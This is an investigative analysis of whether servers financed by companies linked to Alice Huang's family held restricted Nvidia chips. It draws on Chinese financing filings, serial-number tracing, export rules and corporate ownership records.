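A Tencent spokesperson told Reuters that the company had never owned or operated what the spokesperson called the Yangtze River Delta Data Center Cluster Project, and that others had used Tencent's name and trademarks without authorisation. The spokesperson also said that Tencent had invested in Century Huatong for its gaming business, and had never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed or any of Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

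These statements are compatible with the 2020 announcement, since a company can announce a partnership to develop a site and never own or run it. They do not show whether Tencent was ever a customer at the centre. In the Reuters account, the spokesperson said that Tencent uses data-centre hosting providers to support its services but did not say whether this site was one of them. The filings do not establish that Tencent bought, rented or operated the servers, and Lettall's disclosures cannot settle this because Lettall withheld the users' names.

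Nvidia, Century Litong, Century Huatong, Lettall and AVIC did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

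## What the descriptions imply about the chips

The filings that Reuters describes don't name the processors, but one contains a useful number. It lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and puts their computing power at "989 PFLOPs". A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, so the speed of each chip works out as:

989,000 trillion ÷ 1,024 chips = about 966 trillion operations a second

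Three Nvidia chips, the H100, H200 and H800, come within 3% of that. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second without skipping zeros, and the H200 data sheet from Nvidia (2023) shows the same speed. SiliconCat's *NVIDIA H800 SXM5* lists 1,979 trillion for the H800, which appears to be the equivalent figure with zeros skipped.

### Why the total is 989 and not 1,013

If each chip runs at 989 trillion operations a second, 1,024 of them should reach 1,013 petaflops. The filing's total is slightly too low, and two simple mistakes could explain it.

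Someone may have converted teraflops to petaflops by dividing by 1,024, as people often do with computer memory, instead of 1,000. Because there are also 1,024 chips, the two numbers cancel out and leave exactly 989. Alternatively, the filer may have copied the speed of a single chip from a data sheet and written "peta" instead of "tera".

Both explanations start from a chip rated at 989, so they support the identification more strongly than the rough match with 966 does. The filer could also have taken the number from another row of the data sheet, which lists 989 as the H100's speed in a format called TF32 when zeros are skipped. That would still point to the same family of chips.

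But the number is a theoretical maximum and probably came from a brochure. It is evidence of what the filer believed the servers contained, and the registry doesn't check such descriptions.

### Which chips the figure makes unlikely

The table gives totals for 1,024 of each chip. The H20 and B200 speeds are their total processing performance divided by 16, and the Huawei speeds are widely quoted estimates.

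| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | Total for 1,024 chips, petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 (server versions) | 989 | 1,013 |
| H100 (plug-in card) | 756 | 774 |
| A800 | 312 | 319 |
| H20 | About 150 | About 150 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 2,250 | About 2,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 300 to 400 | 310 to 410 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 | About 800 |

HMC Tech's *NVIDIA A800 vs NVIDIA H200 SXM Full Specs* lists a speed for the A800 that is less than a third of what the filing implies, and the H20 is slower still. Among the alternatives, Huawei's Ascend 910C comes closest, but it is about 20% slower than the filing implies. Huawei also began shipping it in volume only in 2025, and the eight-processor deal almost certainly dates from 2024.

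Century Litong's business ties also suggest that the chips are Nvidia's. Reuters calls the company an Nvidia preferred cloud partner. According to 利通电子, its parent Lettall told the Shanghai exchange that it had strategic partnerships with Nvidia and with xFusion, a Chinese server maker that once belonged to Huawei.

Lettall's own capacity figures can't confirm the identification because the company doesn't specify the number format. By the end of 2024 it was renting out 10,000 "P", or petaflops, of computing power that it owned or leased in China, on equipment that appears to have cost 2.56 billion yuan including tax. That capacity would take about 1,260 H100-class servers at 2.0 million yuan each if Lettall counted 16-bit operations without the shortcut, or half as many at 4.0 million yuan each if it counted them with the shortcut. The five leases average about 2.95 million yuan per server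 with tax and interest, which matches neither figure.

The "989 PFLOPs" description covers 128 of the 512 servers in the five leases. Reuters reports no comparable figure for the other 384 servers or for the 252 modules in the Wuhu pledge. The figure therefore makes Blackwell chips unlikely in one deal, but not at every site connected with Alice Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate loan secured on a Blackwell rack.

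### The H800 leaves the legal question open

An H100 or H200 that reached China by 2024 would have needed a US licence. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* dates the first such shipments to 2026, long after these leases. But "989 PFLOPs" fits an H800 imported lawfully before the October 2023 rule just as well as an H100 shipped without a licence in 2024.

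Nvidia kept the H100's 16-bit speed in the H800 but reduced its 64-bit speed and the speed of the link between cards. Integral System compared the plug-in card versions in September 2023. The link fell from 600 gigabytes a second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, and the peak 64-bit speed fell from 51 trillion operations a second to 0.8 trillion. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Either figure could have distinguished an H100 from an H800, but Reuters quotes the 16-bit speed, which is the same for both.

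The delivery dates, from May to September 2024, slightly narrow down which chips the servers contained. Lettall told the exchange that its supplier, "Company 6", had spent Century Litong's deposits on servers. So the supplier was buying servers in 2024, not just selling stock it already had. That makes H800s from before the rule somewhat less likely, though the supplier could have bought older stock. The H200 is also less likely if the deal is one of the two leases whose servers arrived in May, since Nvidia had only begun shipping that chip in the spring.

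Even a confirmed H800 would not show how the chip reached China. A Singapore company bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips that later appeared in Shanghai filings, according to ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation. It is unclear how the Chinese company obtained them, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). An H800 in Shanghai may have come straight from a distributor in 2023 or through another country after the rule changed.

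Even proof that the chips were H100s wouldn't identify the exporter or show what Century Litong knew, because the company ordered the servers through a supplier.

### What the price suggests

The same deal values the servers at up to $450,000 each, or about 3.2 million yuan. In May 2024, distributors in China were selling eight-chip H20 servers for 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan, while comparable Huawei 910B servers started at 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan, according to DT Next's *Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say*. H800 servers cost around 2 million yuan when they went on sale in 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*.

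The only estimate for the H100 is indirect. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in May 2024 that the H20 was selling at half the H100's price, ThePrint reported. Doubling the price of an H20 server gives 2.2 to 2.6 million yuan for an H100 server. But Patel was comparing chips, not whole servers, and may not have meant H100 prices inside China, where scarcity and the risk of smuggling could have pushed them higher.

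The $450,000 may also include more than the hardware. If the deal is the Suyin lease, the figure matches Lettall's guarantee, which appears to include tax and interest. Without tax, the lease comes to 2.83 million yuan per server. At Lettall's borrowing rates of 3.2% to 4.82%, interest would add roughly 5% to 7.5% over 36 months of payments. The leasing firm therefore probably paid about 2.6 to 2.7 million yuan per server before tax, or about 3 million including tax.

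That is still at least twice the price of an H20 server in May 2024. A leasing firm that pays the supplier has little reason to accept double the market price, even if the borrower wants a high valuation. At this price, the servers are unlikely to contain either H20 or Huawei 910B chips.

The price doesn't show which of the three remaining chips the servers contained. The servers cost 30% to 50% more than H800 servers did at launch, but H800s could have become more expensive once Nvidia could no longer supply them freely, and the lease may have included cables and switches. An average price can also cover servers with different chips. According to ServerNews, a company pledged a later group of 193 servers for financing in January 2026 at 485 million yuan, or about 2.5 million each. The group included Dell servers with H800s, 52 Supermicro machines with H100s or H200s, and 119 Gigabyte servers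 whose chips the reporters could not identify.

Prices still offer some evidence about the leased servers without a performance figure. The servers in the AVIC deal cost almost as much as those in the "989 PFLOPs" deal. Even the cheaper servers in the other leases average about 2.4 million yuan each, well above the price of an H20 server.

### What the networking cards suggest

An H100 server commonly has one ConnectX-7 card per chip, according to EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H100 SXM5 80GB*, and some operators add one or two for storage. The 10,000 cards listed at the Shanghai centre would be enough for 1,000 to 1,250 servers at eight to ten cards per server. The 512 leased servers would need only about 4,100 to 5,100 cards.

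Spares would normally account for a few hundred of the remaining cards. The switches that connect servers have their own ports, so they wouldn't use any of the cards, although storage machines might. Century Litong also sold computer parts, including network cards, to Company 6, but that sale came to only 2.6 million yuan.

Other AI servers are a better explanation. Century Litong had bought computing equipment for 683 million yuan by the end of 2024 and rented more from Hangjin Cloud for 306 million. At 2.8 million yuan per server, the average declared value in the five leases, the two amounts together would cover about 350 more servers. ServerNews also reports that a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a company that Alice Huang founded, bought 747 million yuan of computing servers in May and June 2024 and installed them at the site. At the same price, that would be about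 270 more.

Together with the 512 leased servers, these purchases and rentals come to roughly 1,130 servers, which would need 9,000 to 11,300 cards. The estimate is rough because the inventory has no published date and some equipment may appear in more than one company's accounts. Still, the reported purchases and leases could account for all 10,000 cards without any hidden servers.

The cards are also weak evidence that anyone broke export rules. The US limits on AI chips depend mainly on arithmetic speed, and a network card moves data and does very little arithmetic. BIS can still require a licence based on who receives the card or how they use it, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List or the card is for a sufficiently large Chinese supercomputer.

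### The clues compared

| Clue | What it favours | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "989 PFLOPs" for 1,024 chips | H100, H200 or H800 in 128 servers | Which of the three, and whether the description is accurate |
| Deliveries from May to September 2024 | H100s slightly more than H800s from before the October 2023 rule | Whether the supplier found older H800 stock |
| Up to $450,000 per server | A chip well above the H20 or Huawei 910B in price | Which high-end chip, and what else the price included |
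| More than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards | A cluster of about 1,000 servers or more | Who owned the servers and which processors they used |

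## Serial numbers and shipping records

A serial number can identify a server much more precisely than its price or advertised speed can. In November and early December 2026, Bloomberg and The New York Times used serial numbers from Chinese financing filings to identify servers with H100, H200 and Blackwell chips at companies or sites linked to Alice Huang. This is the strongest public evidence about the hardware, but much of it concerns machines not included in the $270 million Reuters counted.

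### How a serial number leads to a chip

Server makers give each machine a serial number, partly so they can honour its warranty. Some run web pages where anyone can enter a serial number and see which product it belongs to. If a Chinese filing includes the number, a reporter can look up the model even when the filing's description is vague.

A server's model doesn't always show which chip is inside, because manufacturers often sell the same model with a choice of processors. For example, ServerNews reports that Bloomberg could determine only that the 52 Super Micro servers pledged in January 2026 had either H100 or H200 chips.

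A match shows what the manufacturer built, but it doesn't prove that the machine still has the same processors or is at the address in the filing. A mistyped or false number could belong to a server somewhere else. A match also doesn't show who moved the machine, by what route, or whether the buyer, the lender or the manufacturer knew that the move needed a US licence.

The serial number helps narrow down when a server reached China. The server must have arrived after the factory built it and, if the filing is accurate, by the time the lender submitted the entry.

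### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Shanghai Innovation Bank's filings for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack. The borrower, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered the rack as security, and the filings listed its location as the Yangtze River Delta centre. Stan reports that Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack.

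A GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet about two metres tall that can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. It holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips and 36 of Nvidia's Grace processors, general-purpose chips that work alongside the Blackwell chips. The Business Times reported that Jensen Huang once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

The rack is the clearest case of a possible export violation among the reported equipment, because exporting Blackwell chips to China has always required a licence. If the rack is in Shanghai, someone almost certainly broke US export rules to get it there. The loan documents don't identify that person, and Shuoyao may have bought the rack from a seller inside China.

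The loan is oddly large. Analysts have estimated that such a rack costs roughly $3 million to $4 million outside China. Scarcity could make it much more expensive in Shanghai, but the loan is roughly four times the price outside China. Shuoyao may well have pledged other equipment too, or the bank may have relied on something else, such as a guarantee.

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same centre when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025. The lender was a finance-leasing firm owned by a local government agency in Shanghai. The GB200 also uses Blackwell chips. "Server" could mean anything from a single unit with a few chips to a full rack of 72.

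The evidence about Kezhan is weaker than the evidence about Shuoyao because it rests on a description rather than a serial number that Bloomberg traced to a manufacturer.

Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, which would total 256 chips at eight per server. If the servers were in the late 2025 documents, they reached China before the January 2026 rule made H200 licences easier to obtain.

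### What ties the two borrowers to Alice Huang

Shuoyao had business dealings with Megaspeed, which it told Bloomberg were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". ServerNews, retelling an earlier Bloomberg report, calls Shuoyao a kind of double of Megaspeed. It also reports that Shuoyao advertised jobs for engineers to work with H100 and H200 chips, at an address half a kilometre from the Yangtze River Delta centre.

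The job advertisements show that Shuoyao expected its staff to work with restricted chips, but not where those chips were, because engineers in Shanghai can operate servers in Malaysia or Indonesia over the internet. The serial number is much better evidence that the chips were in China.

Kezhan's only apparent link to Alice Huang is the building. A parent company in Tokyo controls Kezhan, and a large data centre can house equipment for many unrelated customers. Kezhan's filing is useful evidence of what was at the site, but it provides very little information about Alice Huang.

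### Gigabyte traces the rack to Malaysia

When Bloomberg first asked about the rack, Gigabyte declined to name its original buyer, citing company policy, and said it complied with applicable laws and regulations. Two days later, on 29 November, the company issued a notice to investors with more detail. The serial number belonged to a sample machine that Gigabyte had shipped to a customer in Malaysia at the end of 2025, according to 黃 (2026), in *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞*.

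Gigabyte's spokesperson, Vincent Liu, held a press conference the next day. Gigabyte said that the equipment did not belong in Shanghai and that it could not explain how the servers would have reached the city (Dunya News, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). The company did not name the customer.

Gigabyte confirmed that the serial number was genuine and that the machine had gone to Malaysia, but not that it was in China. AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that the company was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped. It was checking its internal systems against customs documents and had asked the customer for proof of the machine's location. The evidence that the rack reached Shanghai still comes from the loan documents.

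If those documents are right, the rack travelled from Malaysia to Shanghai, directly or through other countries, in less than a year. Gigabyte shipped it in late 2025, and the bank's filings listed it in November 2026.

The accounts differ on how many machines Gigabyte traced. Its investor notice refers to a single sample machine, while reports on the press conference refer to the serial numbers of several servers. Both could describe the same rack, because an NVL72 contains 18 computing units, each of which may have its own serial number.

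Gigabyte's export permit is harder to interpret. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) reports that Gigabyte had obtained permission from the United States, but 黃 mentions an export permit without saying who issued it. In late 2025, sending Blackwell chips to Malaysia did not generally require a US licence unless the customer had a Chinese parent company.

Gigabyte may have meant a permit from Taiwan, which has its own controls on exports of advanced technology, or it may have had some other reason to apply for a US licence. Which permit it was affects any judgment of what Gigabyte and US officials knew about the customer. Either way, a permit for delivery to Malaysia would not have allowed the customer to send the rack on to China.

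TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte believed it had made further, smaller shipments to the same Malaysian customer after the one in late 2025. Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing not to divert servers and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It said it would stop shipments immediately if the customer had broken the agreement.

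Gigabyte has an interest in showing that any breach came after its sale. Its shares fell nearly 6% on the morning of the press conference, and it described itself as a victim, according to DIGITIMES. But investigators could check its account by examining customs records and inspecting the customer's premises. As of 30 November, Gigabyte said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it, and that it would cooperate if new evidence emerged.

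### The New York Times study

The New York Times applied the same method to many more machines. Its reporters searched hundreds of pages of filings in the central bank's registry for the serial numbers of servers that companies had pledged as collateral for loans, then compared the numbers with records on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte. They found nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, according to the article in The Straits Times.

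Most of the servers had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell chips. The H100 and H200 servers went to Wuhu Century Longteng in Anhui and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, which both operate data centres. This suggests the 28 Blackwell servers were at the company in Inner Mongolia. If the other servers all had H100 or H200 chips, the Anhui and Shanghai companies had about 370 between them, or close to 3,000 chips at eight per server. The New York Times connects all three companies to Alice Huang or her family.

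The New York Times found that some filings used the word "module" for machines whose serial numbers appeared on the server makers' websites. In those filings, a module seems to have been a whole server rather than a board of processors. This makes it more likely that the 252 modules Wuhu Century Longteng pledged to Ping An Bank were also complete servers.

### Why the filing dates matter for the H200

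The filing dates matter mainly for the H200, because in December 2025 President Trump changed US policy on selling that chip to China.

Many of the filings The New York Times examined predate Trump's decision. An H200 server listed in one of those filings was in China at a time when BIS would ordinarily have refused an export licence. An exporter could in theory have obtained one anyway, but it is hard to believe that BIS made a long series of exceptions for companies in this group.

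A lawful explanation is more plausible for the later filings. By April 2026, when Wuhu Century Longteng pledged its 252 modules, an exporter could apply to sell H200s to China under the new terms. But those terms covered only exports from the United States, so a server that came from Taiwan or through Malaysia would not have qualified. Tom's Hardware names ByteDance and Tencent as recipients of the first licensed shipments and reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong. The H200s in Anhui therefore probably were not exported under license, though a 2026 filing date alone does not rule that out.

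### What Super Micro and Nvidia said

In a written statement to The New York Times, Super Micro denied doing business with the companies tied to Alice Huang's family. It said it was working with authorities and the industry against the "shared challenge of illicit diversion". Earlier in November, it had told Bloomberg that it had not sold servers to the Chinese companies connected with the Shanghai site and had no relationship with the site.

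These statements are compatible with the serial numbers. Servers often pass through distributors and other middlemen before they reach a data centre, so Super Micro could have built the machines without dealing with the companies that pledged them. The first buyer's name would be much more useful than a general denial. Gigabyte gave at least the first buyer's country for one rack. When The New York Times asked about its larger set of servers, Gigabyte requested the records and said it was looking into the matter.

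*Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US prosecutors have separately charged three men tied to Super Micro with diverting servers to China. One has pleaded guilty, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant.

In an earlier case, Reuters found in April 2024 that Chinese organisations had obtained Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers containing restricted Nvidia chips through local resellers. According to TechSpot, Reuters could not determine whether the resellers had bought the servers before the stricter US rules took effect in November 2023. Gigabyte said at the time that it followed Taiwanese law and international regulations.

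Nvidia did not respond to The New York Times' request for comment. On 30 November, it said it planned to hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its chips. Such software might let Nvidia detect a diversion as it happens. Serial numbers in loan filings usually reveal a diversion months or years later, and only if the new owner borrows against the machine.

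### The Aperia servers

On 13 November, two weeks before the Blackwell report, Bloomberg described another group of servers that had apparently reached Shanghai without passing through Megaspeed. Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company then an official Nvidia cloud partner, had bought 22 Dell servers with H800 chips. The same servers later appeared in the filings of a subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a company Alice Huang founded.

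Bloomberg relied on Chinese filings and a person familiar with Aperia's purchase, according to EconoTimes. Bloomberg could not establish whether Alice Huang took part in the deal through which Longteng obtained the servers.

ServerNews describes the equipment as smuggled, but for the 22 Dell servers that depends on whether they entered China before the H800 rules changed in late 2023. The filings date from January 2026, so they show only that the servers had arrived by then. Dell stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025, citing concerns about unauthorised movement of equipment. Aperia therefore probably bought the servers between the spring of 2023, when the H800 was new, and early 2025. They could have entered China without a licence only in roughly the first six months of that period.

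The evidence is stronger for the 52 Super Micro servers in the same group. Whether they held H100s or H200s, they needed a licence that BIS would normally have refused until mid-January 2026. To qualify for the new policy, the servers would have had to arrive with a licence and within days of the rule change.

Police in Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive, who was accused of defrauding server suppliers, in early 2025. He did not admit guilt. By then Nvidia had removed Aperia from its list of partners and no longer counted it as a customer. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling.

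In the summer of 2026, prosecutors charged executives of Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and two other companies with smuggling restricted Nvidia chips to China. ServerNews does not include a response from the executives. A conviction would make it more plausible that the 22 Dell servers left Singapore unlawfully, but prosecutors would still need evidence about those machines.

### Import records from Indonesia

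Import records can show a server's earlier movements. Records from ImportGenius, which sells trade data, show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. The subsidiary's suppliers included Giga Computing, a Gigabyte unit, according to TechSpot, which cites an earlier Reuters review. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

These imports may have been lawful, because the general licence requirement for Indonesia began only in November 2026. The records show that the goods entered Indonesia but don't show what happened to them afterwards. Investigators could connect the imports to Shanghai by matching serial numbers from the shipments with those in the Chinese filings.

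Combining the Indonesian records with Gigabyte's account of the Blackwell rack would also be a mistake. Gigabyte sent the rack to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Megaspeed has subsidiaries there, but this isn't evidence that one of them bought it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in November that it was reviewing its compliance with export controls.

### Are these machines among Reuters' 764?

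Wuhu Century Longteng, which pledged 252 of the 764, also appears in the New York Times study, so the two reports may describe some of the same equipment.

| Equipment | Company | Among the 764? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 512 leased servers | Century Litong | Yes |
| 252 modules | Wuhu Century Longteng | Yes |
| About 370 servers with H100 or H200 chips | Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng | Wuhu's share may be |
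| 28 servers with Blackwell chips | Probably the company in Inner Mongolia | Probably not |
| 193 Dell, Super Micro and Gigabyte servers | A subsidiary of Shanghai Longteng | Probably not |
| One GB300 rack | Shanghai Shuoyao | Probably not |
| A GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips | Shanghai Kezhan | Probably not |

TechSpot points out that much of the equipment in the Reuters report was at the same Shanghai site as the Blackwell rack. But Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, is not one of the two companies that account for the 764.

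The Reuters and New York Times counts probably overlap by no more than the 252 Wuhu modules. Together, the two reports cover about 910 machines if all 252 are among the nearly 400 servers, and about 1,160 if none are. The higher figure is the sum of the two counts and is probably too high.

The 193 servers in the Aperia report could also overlap with the New York Times count. ServerNews reports that Shanghai Longjie pledged the Gigabyte servers, and this company may be Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. But the two groups cannot match completely. The January 2026 pledge included 171 servers from Super Micro and Gigabyte. Adding Wuhu's 252 modules and the 28 Blackwell servers gives 451, well above "nearly 400". The New York Times must have left out some of these machines, perhaps because it did not have their filings or could not identify their chips.

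Reuters cautioned that its records did not establish whether any of the $270 million in servers held restricted chips. If the 252 Wuhu modules are among the servers that The New York Times identified, the serial numbers establish that about a third of the 764 servers did. The serial-number reports do not appear to cover Century Litong's 512 servers, so the best evidence for those is still their computing power, price and delivery dates.

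## How the companies are tied to Alice Huang

No published account of the corporate records shows Alice Huang owning or managing either company behind the 764 servers and modules. The Reuters headline calls the firms "Alice Huang-linked", but the article describes them as businesses connected to her "family and associates". They are linked to her mainly through her sister, Huang Yu, and an investor named Kang Wei, who both once had formal ties to companies in the group. But the known records don't show that Huang Yu or Kang Wei controlled either company when it raised the money.

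### Huang Yu and Kang Wei

Reuters states that Kang is Alice Huang's husband. A week later, The New York Times wrote only that he "appears to be" her husband, in an article published by The Straits Times. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Husband Built $9 Billion AI Network With China's Help* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, also calls him her husband. The New York Times may have had less evidence, because Chinese company records list directors and shareholders but not their spouses.

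There may also be a business tie apart from the marriage. Kang ran a mutual fund company before founding Hexi Investment, a private fund manager in Shanghai, in July 2010. Alice Huang began her career at Hexi, according to *Alice Huang's Rise* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite. But according to AsiaOne's *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman* (2026), she reportedly started in television journalism, then worked in banking and investment management. Hexi could have been her first job in finance, but the accounts aren't consistent enough to be sure.

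NDTV reports that proposed investments linked to Kang's enterprises exceeded $9 billion between 2021 and 2024, though its headline describes them as a network he "built". Proposed investments may never be made, or may be made with other people's money, so the figure is a poor measure of what Kang owned.

### Century Litong

Century Litong, which leased up to 512 of the servers, began in 2023 as a subsidiary of Shanghai Century Longteng. An investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang once held shares in Century Longteng, as did a Shanghai state-backed fund, according to AsiaOne's version of the Reuters report. A 2022 government announcement named Kang as Century Longteng's executive director. Reuters doesn't say how large the investment company's stake was or when it sold. Century Huatong, the gaming company that developed the Shanghai data centre, now wholly controls Century Longteng.

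Lettall, the listed manufacturer that guaranteed the leases, invested in Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024. Its guarantee plan of 23 April 2024, published under its Chinese name as 利通电子 (2024), puts its stake at 95.10%, so Century Longteng could still have held at most 4.90%. Reuters dates the first of Century Litong's five leases to May 2024.

The family's share of that remainder would have been smaller still. Suppose the investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang still owned 30% of Century Longteng in April 2024. Its indirect interest in Century Litong would have been:

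30% × 4.90% = about 1.5%

A holder of 4.90% could not have blocked a decision at Century Litong unless the company's charter gave small shareholders special rights. Chinese law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger, and Lettall alone held far more than that.

Century Litong signed a second lease in June 2024, around the time Lettall bought the last of the shares. The other three leases date from July, November and December, when Lettall already owned the whole company. They make up 614 million of the 1,337 million yuan in lease contracts.

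On 20 April, Lettall's board approved a plan for guarantees of up to 1.5 billion yuan, almost 90% of the company's net assets, subject to a shareholder vote. It proposed that Lettall's chairman sign the documents. The plan includes no counter-guarantee, which is a promise by someone else to repay the guarantor if it has to pay out. Lettall was therefore ready to take the whole risk itself. It would be strange to do this for a company that someone else secretly controlled, though the guarantees don't rule out a private arrangement.

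The plan also declares that the guarantees involved no related parties. Stock exchange rules define related parties by their ties to the listed company, for example as major shareholders, directors or close relatives of directors. The declaration would therefore cover Alice Huang's family only if they had such a tie to Lettall, and it has no bearing on who founded Century Litong.

The remaining link during the leases was a shared site, as Century Litong kept most or all of the leased servers at the data centre that Century Huatong had developed. A data-centre operator supplies space, power and cooling, and it usually knows a good deal about its customers' equipment. But hosting that equipment doesn't give the operator ownership of it, let alone give ownership to a former director of one of the operator's subsidiaries.

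### Wuhu Century Longteng

The family tie to Wuhu Century Longteng is much stronger. The New York Times reports that Kang chaired the company until 2024, and Huang Yu controlled it through investment vehicles until early 2026, according to China Money Network.

Huang Yu's reported control of Wuhu Century Longteng ended at most a few months before the company pledged 252 modules to Ping An Bank in April 2026. Strictly speaking, Alice Huang's sister no longer controlled the company when it made the pledge. But banks often take weeks or months to arrange a $70 million loan, so the company may have started talking to Ping An while she was still in charge.

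The date of the pledge also doesn't show when the company acquired the modules. If it bought them in 2025, it did so while Huang Yu controlled it, and a later owner only borrowed against them. The purchase matters more than the loan in tracing how restricted chips reached China. If any filing in the New York Times study from before the December 2025 decision on the H200 concerns Wuhu Century Longteng, the company held restricted chips while Huang Yu controlled it.

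China Money Network doesn't say who took over from her or at what price. A sale to an unrelated company at a market price would suggest that her ties had really ended, while a transfer to a colleague or relative for a token sum would not.

The similar names of Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Century Longteng are only weak evidence that they are parent and subsidiary, because the reports give them different controlling owners, Huang Yu for one and Century Huatong for the other. China Money Network does, however, describe the Wuhu business as an expansion of the same corporate network.

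### Century Huatong, 7Road and Megaspeed

Century Huatong owns 70% of a company where Alice Huang herself used to be a director. China Money Network doesn't name the company or say when she served, so it is unclear whether she was still a director when Century Litong took out its leases.

Century Huatong also owns a stake in the gaming company 7Road Holdings. 7Road's former overseas subsidiary took the name Megaspeed in 2023, the year Alice Huang gained control of it. CTB with Zhou Zhou adds that Century Huatong and 7Road are both part of a chain of deals around Kang's Hexi Investment, and that the same investors and partnerships often reappear in those deals.

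This is good evidence that the people involved had done business together for years. It doesn't show that Alice Huang controlled Century Huatong, because Century Huatong is the owner, holding most of a company she once helped to run. A stake in 7Road is also not a stake in Megaspeed, which is no longer a 7Road subsidiary.

Century Huatong's shareholder list makes family control look unlikely. The company published its ten largest holders as of 28 October 2026 in a notice about a share buyback. Wang Ji held the most, with 10.37%, and a Tencent company held 10.11%. Alice Huang, Huang Yu and Kang are not on the list. The tenth-largest holder had 1.22%, so none of the three could have held more than that in their own name.

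They could still have held shares through someone else. Four of the ten holders are Shanghai partnerships or companies whose owners the notice doesn't identify. One of them acts together with Wang, according to a June 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The other three together hold 4.71%, less than half of Wang's stake, and nothing connects them to Alice Huang's family. Huxiu also reports that Century Huatong has no controlling shareholder.

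Huxiu reports that in 2024 China's securities regulator found false goodwill figures and improperly recorded revenue in Century Huatong's annual reports for 2018 to 2022. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. These findings are a reason for caution about Century Huatong's disclosures in general. The shareholder list is more dependable than those accounts because it draws on records from China's central securities depository, which keeps the register of shareholders.

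### The other companies in the New York Times study

The New York Times also found ties to Alice Huang and her family at Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng and at a company in Inner Mongolia.

Longjie Yaoteng may have a more direct link to Alice Huang than either company in the Reuters total. If it is the Shanghai Longjie in the ServerNews account of the January 2026 pledge, it is linked to her through Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, which she founded, rather than through her sister or Kang. She may no longer have run Shanghai Longteng at the time of the pledge.

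These two companies don't appear to account for any of the $270 million. Their ties make it more plausible that a wider group of related companies was buying AI servers, but those ties don't provide the information missing from the records on Century Litong.

### The links on the dates of the deals

| Company | Recorded tie | Kind of tie | When it applied | Position when the company raised the money |
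|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century Litong | Began under Shanghai Century Longteng, in which an investment company linked to Huang Yu and Kang once held shares | Former ownership, indirect | From 2023 | At most 4.90% in April 2024; nothing after mid-2024 |
| Century Litong | Kept servers at the centre that Century Huatong developed | Shared site | From 2023 | Still applied |
| Shanghai Century Longteng | Kang was executive director | Directorship | 2022 | Unknown; not a party to the leases |
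| Wuhu Century Longteng | Huang Yu controlled it through investment vehicles | Ownership by a family member | Until early 2026 | Ended shortly before the April 2026 pledge |
| Wuhu Century Longteng | Kang was chair | Directorship | Until 2024 | Ended |
| Century Huatong | Owns 70% of a company where Alice Huang was a director | Former directorship | Not given | Unknown; not a party to either company's deals |
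| Megaspeed | Was an overseas subsidiary of 7Road, in which Century Huatong has an interest | Former ownership | Until it left 7Road; renamed in 2023 | Not a party to either company's deals |

Century Litong's servers make up about $200 million of the $270 million, or 74%. The company's link to Alice Huang is mostly that it started out under a parent in which her relatives had an interest at some point. The link is closer for the remaining $70 million, because her sister controlled the Wuhu company until shortly before the loan.

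### Could influence have outlasted formal control?

Megaspeed says Alice Huang stayed with the company for about 21 months after her name disappeared from Singapore's register, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on corporate records.

Something similar could have happened in China. A former owner can ask a friend to hold shares under a private agreement, or lend the company money on terms that give the lender a say in its decisions. Managers may also keep taking instructions from the person who hired them. These arrangements might not appear in a public register.

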